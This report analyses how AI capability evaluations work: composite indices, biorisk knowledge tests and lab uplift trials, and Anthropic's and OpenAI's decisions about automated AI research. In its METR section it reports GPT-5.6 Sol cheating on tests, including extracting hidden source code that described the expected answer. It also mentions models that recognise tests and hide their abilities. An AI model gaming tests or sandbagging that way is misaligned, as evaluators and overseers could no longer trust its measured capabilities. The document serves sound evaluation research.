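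Kearns's structured capabilities model, published in February 2026, combines parts of observational scaling laws and latent factor models. Size influences capabilities, as in a scaling law, and capabilities produce scores with some measurement error, as in a latent factor model. Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, using the separate tasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. His model did better than latent factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it no longer had a dominant factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores more accurately than observational scaling laws did on benchmarks unlike those used for fitting.

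This finding supports separating model size from skill when an index has to predict something new. It doesn't show that the method works for dangerous capabilities, which the research didn't cover. Regulators could also struggle to apply the method to the leading commercial models, because developers often keep the sizes of these models secret.

An index that mostly tracks model size may be good enough for a rule about the most advanced models in general, because large models tend to be advanced. It is much less suitable for finding a small model trained intensively on virology.

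### Specialist models with low index scores

Suppose a regulator averages ten tests with equal weights, nine general and one on virology. The reference model and the specialist below are invented.

| | Nine general tests | Virology test | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% on each | 40% | 67% |
| Specialist | 50% on each | 90% | 54% |

The specialist is far better at virology, but its average falls 13 points short of the threshold. Even a perfect virology score would raise that average only to 55%. Under the staged procedure in the Joint Research Centre proposal, it could miss the MMLU-Pro cut-off, which would end the testing. None of the proposal's tests covers virology.

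Statistical weights can reduce a hazard test's influence on the combined score. Suppose three of four benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.7, while the fourth, a hazard test, correlates with each of them at only 0.2. The first principal component gives the hazard test about 40% of the weight it gives each of the others. This makes sense if the low correlation comes from noise in the hazard test. But if the test measures a separate skill, it gets less weight because it captures something the other benchmarks don't, which is why a regulator would want it in the index.

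Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on the index even if they are very capable in their own field. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the separate indices it calculates for particular fields. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. The main index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity index. Until it did, a model could have become much better at hacking with hardly any effect on its index score.

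A separate index can reveal a gap between models that some observers have missed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, around 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some observers had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were using results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

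Mythos Preview was not a weak model with one strong skill, so it doesn't prove that the general index would miss a dangerous specialist. The cyber index can also mask differences between skills. Its benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Finding new flaws is a different skill, and Epoch AI was much less sure how far the model had advanced there. Anyone who splits a general index by field still has to decide how finely to divide each field.

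### How well general ability predicts specific skills

A defender of a single index can reply that specialists like the invented model are rare, because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI's data partly support this. The median rank correlation across its benchmarks was 0.73, and benchmarks from different categories agreed nearly as well as those from the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component captured about half of the variation in scores.

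But models with equal general ability can still differ a lot in a particular skill. If the skill has a linear correlation of 0.73 with general ability, then general ability explains about half of the variation in it, and the skill's standard deviation among models of equal general ability is still √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68 of its standard deviation among all models. Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates tends to raise the correlation, so it may be lower among the models that a regulator has to compare at any one time.

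The analysis also found a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, that Epoch named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that Claude's advantage in software engineering had persisted, while the gap in mathematics might be narrowing. Developers' priorities therefore seem to affect which skills a model has.

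Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want versatile models. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A composite index would be much less safe to rely on in a contingent world, since a developer or a malicious user could train a model for a single hazardous skill and leave its other scores almost unchanged.

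Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that models haven't seen in training, correlate with general capability. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual, though, because they don't know what the training data contained.

An experiment would give stronger evidence about whether a low combined score can rule out a dangerous skill. Researchers could take several models of average ability, train copies of them on one harmless but specialised laboratory subject, and test the copies on both that subject and the general benchmarks. If the specialised scores rose sharply while the general scores barely moved, a low combined score could not rule out a dangerous skill. If every attempt to raise the specialised score also raised the general one, or if neither moved much, the case for relying on the combined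 score would be stronger.

Evaluators could also fit an index without any hazard tests and check how well it predicts the results of those tests. The average error matters less than the number of models that pass a hazard test while scoring below the index threshold. One such model would show that the index can miss a danger, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it doesn't. If 30 models produced no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that assumes the 30 are a random sample of future models. They wouldn't be, because developers who know the threshold may train their models differently.

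## Biology: knowledge tests against laboratory trials

Evaluators also test for each hazard directly, because a general index can miss a hazardous skill. In biology, these tests range from multiple-choice questions that a model answers in seconds to trials in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory. The two kinds of test gave very different impressions of mid-2025 models. Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for one of those models before anyone had published a large laboratory trial.

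### What the tests ask

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, found that developers most often reported results on three published sets of questions, including WMDP and LAB-Bench. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. Many of them read like a science quiz, perhaps because the designers built WMDP to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. LAB-Bench covers the work of a research assistant, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures and spotting errors in laboratory instructions. Its designers inserted those errors themselves, and an attacker could look up the correct instructions.

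Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. Its questions draw on practical knowledge that researchers seldom write down. Each question usually lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed on one in 16 questions with four statements and about one in a thousand with ten. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, so a score of 40% is far above expert level, even though it would be a poor result on most exams.

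These question sets test a model working alone. In a planning trial, novices write a plan for obtaining a weapon, with or without a model's help, and graders mark the plan against a list of necessary steps, but nobody tries it out. In a laboratory trial, novices carry out harmless versions of some of the steps with real equipment. This trial is closer to the real task, but the organisers supply the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

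### Two studies of the same generation of models

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

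Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% overall. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert average. But models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%, so the novices were failing to get or trust answers that the models could give.

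Models didn't help on every task. On a long virology design problem, novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All participants had received the published paper the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model. Some instructions were also missing, so the result is hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

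For their trial, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

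The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

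The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%). By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

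Other results point to a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. By pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been.

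The trial only partly supports a common explanation for the gap between the two studies, that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that explanation. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are failures of knowledge or reasoning, which a computer-based test could have caught.

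An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a result more favourable to AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The totals after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports three successes in the internet group but its description adds up to two.

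Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise there is little room to measure uplift. The task in the trial by Hong and colleagues met that condition, but it was also too hard for most people who had models. A useful task has to be difficult without AI and feasible with it, and organisers may not know whether a task meets both conditions until they have run the trial.

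### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its ASL-3 Standard and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with those of the less strict ASL-2. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, since rewritten, ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

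Part of the evidence came from a planning trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no such trial for the other six developers it covers, although OpenAI and Meta had run planning trials on earlier models.

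According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk in its system card, the document that reports a model's test results. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. The card didn't give the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold.

Opus 4's reported uplift was 2.53-fold, which implies a score of about 63% and is about half the threshold. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that experts who probed the model saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

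Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". So the decision didn't depend on whether the model had passed the fivefold mark. A policy that required safeguards only above that mark would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 without them on the same evidence.

Ho and Berg judged the decision largely justified, even though they thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a bioweapon. These judgements are consistent, because weak tests are also poor evidence of safety. They are more critical of how little developers disclose. Without the scoring rules or the reasons for a threshold, outsiders have to take the developer's word for what a result means.

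### Ratios of accuracy and ratios of completion

It is tempting to compare the two larger studies by setting "4.16 times as accurate" beside "0.79 times as likely to finish". But they are different kinds of number. Zhang and colleagues label the interval around 4.16, which runs from 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

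odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the success rate with models and p₀ the rate without. A rise from 5% to 17% is a 3.4-fold increase in accuracy but about a 3.9-fold increase in the odds. The two measures diverge much more when success is common. The table below computes both for several outcomes, treating average scores as success rates.

| Study | Outcome | Without models | With models | Ratio | Odds ratio |
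|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic's planning trial | Score for the plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Success at first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
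| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A regulator might require safeguards for any model with at least a fivefold uplift. If uplift means the plain ratio, only the Virology Capabilities Test triggers the rule. If it means the odds ratio, the planning trial, the Los Alamos pilot and the pathogen test trigger it too. With a twofold threshold and the plain ratio, four of the seven outcomes trigger it. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the study, the outcome chosen within it and how uplift is calculated, even before accounting for uncertainty.

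The baseline score also limits how large a plain ratio can be. More than half of the internet group in the laboratory trial grew cells, so even perfect success with models would have been only a 1.8-fold increase. Novices who answered virology questions without models scored about as low as they would have by guessing on the shortest questions, so the ratio there could be very large.

The same improvement can produce a large gain in accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and no detectable gain in completion, the share of people who get everything right. Suppose that finishing a project requires three independent decisions, and that a model raises a novice's chance of getting each one right from 5% to 17%. The chance of getting all three right rises from 0.0125% to 0.49%, a 39-fold increase. But in a trial with 77 people in each group, probably nobody would finish in either group,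 and the researchers would report no difference. Real steps aren't independent, and people can retry them, so this example shows only that the two findings are compatible.

### Mid-2025 models in the undetermined region

In the reduction pair, a poor result on the question tests rules out the dangerous capability, and a positive result in the laboratory trial establishes it. The mid-2025 models did well on the questions but didn't help significantly more novices finish the laboratory sequence, so their status is undetermined.

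Ho and Berg regard a low score on biology questions as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as highly ambiguous. A clear benefit in a laboratory trial would be hard to dismiss, because people would have done real work that they couldn't otherwise do. But it would show only that the model helps with the stages in the trial. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks.

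An "undetermined" result still provides some evidence. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the models doubled a novice's odds of success and that they had no effect. A trial with 36% power to detect a doubling would miss a real one 64% of the time, and would find no significant benefit at least 95% of the time if there was none. A result with no significant benefit should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. Participants with models did slightly worse in this trial, which lowers it a bit further. This is a small change for a trial that took eight weeks and 153 people, and a poor basis for declaring the models safe.

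Question tests also have a weakness when used to rule out a capability. Evaluators usually run them on the model alone, assuming that a person using the model won't do better. That assumption mostly held in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8% while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The difference may be partly because the novices had the internet and several models to compare, and a few had found some of the questions online. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability would still be wise to give the model a search tool and let a person work with it.

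### The place of benchmarks in a hierarchy of evidence

Laboratory trials may be too slow to serve as an official measure. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the participants with access to models received it on day 28, so they didn't use the same set of models throughout.

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sets out four levels of evidence: theoretical arguments, computer-based tests, laboratory trials with people, and actual incidents. SecureBio compares computer-based tests to the test-tube studies that come before clinical trials of a drug. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A trial large enough to be informative costs millions, and SecureBio expects researchers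 to repeat one perhaps once a year.

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has an interest in defending benchmarks, but it openly acknowledges their defects. These include leaked answers, poor elicitation, models that recognise a test and hide what they can do, and developers' incentive to keep scores low. SecureBio still argues that benchmarks can rule out a capability when a model does badly despite proper elicitation. It adds that wrongly ruling out a danger in biology does far more harm than a false alarm.

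The objection that trials go out of date applies mainly to trials that find no benefit. If a trial shows that a model gives novices real help, a more capable successor can presumably do so as well, as a reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out, so a positive result can justify safeguards for a whole line of models. A negative result needs repeating because the next model may provide help that this one didn't. Laboratory trials are therefore suited to ruling a dangerous capability in, but would be very poor at ruling one out.

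To connect the two levels, SecureBio mainly proposes that researchers study trial records to see where models helped or misled participants, then build benchmark tasks that measure the same things. It calls these "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. The trial by Hong and colleagues already suggests one, since wrong DNA sequences held participants back. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, 11 of 13 newer models solved each of the ten problems in a computer-based test of DNA design at least once in three attempts. The obstacle of wrong DNA sequences may therefore have shrunk since 2025, but the test is small and differs from the laboratory task, and agents did the work themselves instead of helping a novice.

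A benchmark that correlates with uplift also needs checking against more than one trial. With a single trial, researchers can find many benchmark tasks that seem to explain the result, but they can't tell which would predict the next one. They would need trials with models of clearly different ability, including at least one in which the models helped. Until then, a benchmark chosen this way is a reasonable guess about uplift and shouldn't count as a measurement of it.

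### Newer models and the Beam report

Reflection, which developed Beam, had much the same pattern of evidence as Anthropic but reached a different decision. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. It scored above the expert reference on all four knowledge tests in the report, but its rank among the 13 models varied widely from test to test.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
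|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | 52.0% | 21.1% | tied for 3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 31% | 1 |
| Agent task in DNA design | 82.1% | none given | 11 |
| Agent task on the screening of DNA orders | 27.9% | none given | 11 |

Some of these ranks mean little because the top five models on the pathogen test scored within one percentage point of each other, and each agent task used only ten DNA sequences. Still, Beam would look like one of the most worrying open models on the virology and pathogen questions, and among the least worrying on the agent tasks.

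Reflection also ran a planning trial with 20 novices, who had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

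The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group working without a model. The many zeros suggest that most novices got little from either model in five hours. But with ten people per group, one non-zero score is compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores from almost nothing to about 45%. If an attack needs only one capable person, the single score of 56 matters more than the median.

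Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", the rating it also gave Beam for chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its framework measures how much a model adds to what other open-weight models already offer, while Anthropic asked whether it could rule out a given level of danger. Beam could add nothing to the danger from existing models even if all of them were dangerous. Reflection's rating is therefore consistent with these models' undetermined status but doesn't resolve it. If every developer compared its model only with the last one released, the field could cross a threshold without any model counting as a material change.

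The knowledge tests can now rule out dangerous capability in few models. With the pass mark set at expert level, the pathogen test would leave all 13 models in the report undetermined. Harder tests could rule out more. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out suitable changes to published laboratory protocols. It uses 149 changes that scientists had made during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These tasks concern routine biology and end with a written answer, so evaluators would still have to show that a model scoring below some level can't help a novice do harm.

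Better rule-in evidence will have to come from new trials. SecureBio reports that Active Site, the organisation behind the trial by Hong and colleagues, plans more trials to cover other threat models and fix problems in the design. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. A trial with easier tasks, more training in using the models and more participants would be much more likely to detect a moderate benefit. Including a model from mid-2025 as a baseline would help researchers tell whether a different result came from better models or from a better trial.

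## AI research and cyberattack: how developers decided when measures conflicted

The danger in automated AI research is a feedback loop in which models speed up the development of more capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal this effect, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. Developers can observe automated AI research more directly than bioweapons uplift, because AI research goes on inside their companies every day and nobody can safely test a biological attack. Outsiders see little of what developers observe, but the decisions that developers published in 2026 show which evidence they relied on when their measures conflicted.

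### Five indicators of automated AI research

| Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|
| Task suite | a model's scores on a fixed set of research and engineering problems |
| Time horizon | the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time |
| Staff survey | employees' opinions of what a model could do, or of how much faster it makes them |
| Share of work led by AI | the proportion of a company's research that AI mostly carries out while people supervise |
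| Rate of progress | how fast new models improve, compared with an earlier period |

Task suites and time horizons measure how a model performs in tests, while surveys and the share of work measure how one company uses it. The rate of progress is the measure closest to the feared outcome, but it also rises when a developer hires more researchers or buys more chips.

### One model with three time horizons

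The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. METR times people doing the tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. A horizon of three hours doesn't mean that a model works for three hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

This worked well enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. METR estimated its horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend.

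OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to score. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

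| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work.

An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on ten and fails six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure would put the horizon above 16 hours. A capable model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends mostly on a small number of long ones, and a few decisions about how to score cheating can change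 it substantially.

Counting cheating as failure measures how well a model does the work as instructed, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result, which is poor evidence of research ability, although breaking a test may take skills that are useful for hacking. Discarding the attempts fits Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability as what a model would reliably do if it tried, since a model that cheats has arguably not tried the task, but doing so left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

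The scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below the "at least" 16 hours METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Either of the other estimates would put GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence because relying on it assumes there was no sudden jump, which is one of the things a test should detect. The benchmark scores are more informative, but they came from OpenAI, the company under assessment.

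OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Its policy required further safeguards for a model that could. Anthropic had built suites of research tasks to rule out this capability, but according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model passed most of them, so the suites could no longer rule it out.

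Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and compares three models on some of these tasks. The last column gives Anthropic's estimates of how many hours an expert would need to reach each mark.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code, best result | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
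| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot's controller | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 (no estimate) |

Mythos Preview has the best score in all six rows. Opus 4.5 scores higher than Opus 4.6 in three rows and lower in the other three, so the suite doesn't clearly rank the two older models. Chance may partly explain this, since Anthropic ran 30 trials of each task and reported only the best score for most tasks.

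The speedup also depended on the software around the model. With Anthropic's standard set-up, Opus 4.6 made the low-level code at most 190 times faster, just short of the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. With an experimental set-up, it made the code 427 times faster, well above the speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for a higher level of capability but narrowly failed one for a lower level. The failed test uses 45 hard software problems to check for an earlier milestone, the ability to do engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours. The model solved 21.24 problems on average, and the pass mark was 22.5. The result had no practical effect because Anthropic had already met its own requirements for the milestone.

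Because the task suites were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better tools and surrounding software could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

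METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so if all 16 had privately put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed it did. The survey's title and headings stated that its purpose was to help rule a capability level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of those conversations. One of the five people contacted never directly gave a revised answer, so the final count was really 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

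METR also objected to the survey's question about whether AI could replace researchers. AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then become much faster without any researcher being fully replaced, so even a perfect survey about replacement would not measure all of the danger.

Despite these faults, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this on its own test results and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. When it published the review in May 2026, METR acknowledged that some of this evidence had appeared only after the model's release. The absence of such reports can reassure people about an existing model, but it can't help a developer choose safeguards before release.

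Anthropic didn't rely entirely on its own verdict. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its safeguards wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. As it had for biology with Claude Opus 4, it took a precaution without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the rate of progress

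By April Anthropic had rewritten its policy and replaced the threshold about entry-level researchers. To meet the new one, a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic therefore needed a way to measure the pace of AI progress.

It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and added internal benchmarks. It then plotted its best models' scores over time, chose one model as a breakpoint and fitted a straight line to the scores on each side:

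slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it.

A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide partly because few models come after the breakpoint. Suppose a developer's best score has risen by one point a month, with models at months 12, 15 and 18 scoring 112, 115 and 118. The next model, at month 21, scores 127 instead of the expected 121. For simplicity, the table below measures the pace after the breakpoint with a straight line from there to the newest model.

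| Breakpoint | Rise to the newest model | Points per month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 15 points in 9 months | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Month 15 | 12 points in 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| Month 18 | 9 points in 3 months | 3 | 3 |

The same six-point surprise gives a ratio below 2, exactly 2 or well above it. The developer would need scores from later models to tell whether the pace had changed or one model had been unusually good.

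Anthropic's estimate was uncertain for other reasons too. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and another reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered its score. Later models' scores don't resolve this uncertainty. R&D World reports index scores of 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 155.5 for Opus 4.8, compared with 158.3 for Mythos Preview, but both Opus models belong to a much cheaper line. Anthropic's method also ignores any model that doesn't beat the previous best, so neither could lower the slope ratio.

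Anthropic uses the slope ratio only to rule out an acceleration caused by AI, because progress can also accelerate for other reasons. The ratios for Mythos Preview couldn't rule out a doubling, so Anthropic had to argue that AI hadn't caused the rise.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that these people had made the gains without significant help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence and the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers some more detail.

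It also argued that the slope reflects work done with older models, so any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from those models. This is correct, but it is a serious weakness in the measure, because the slope can show a model's effect on progress only after the developer has used that model to build the next one. That is too late to decide on safeguards for the first model.

In the early weeks, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias and could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

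Anthropic's remaining argument concerned productivity. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that overall progress increases much less than this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By its estimate, doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain that it observed. A simple way to express the relationship is

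pace = productivity^ε,

where ε, the elasticity, describes how strongly progress responds to productivity. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double the pace, ε is about 0.19.

| Elasticity (ε) | Pace with a 4-fold productivity gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | about 40-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | about 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the model would already have reached the doubling. The argument therefore depends on how much computing power limits research, which outsiders can't easily estimate for a private company. It also depends on employees' estimates of their own productivity, and METR is sceptical of such estimates because of its earlier experiments with software developers.

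Anthropic surveyed staff again, this time 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had before, but didn't hold any. The initial answers resembled those for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was clearly more capable. With so few respondents, the survey could hardly have distinguished the two models.

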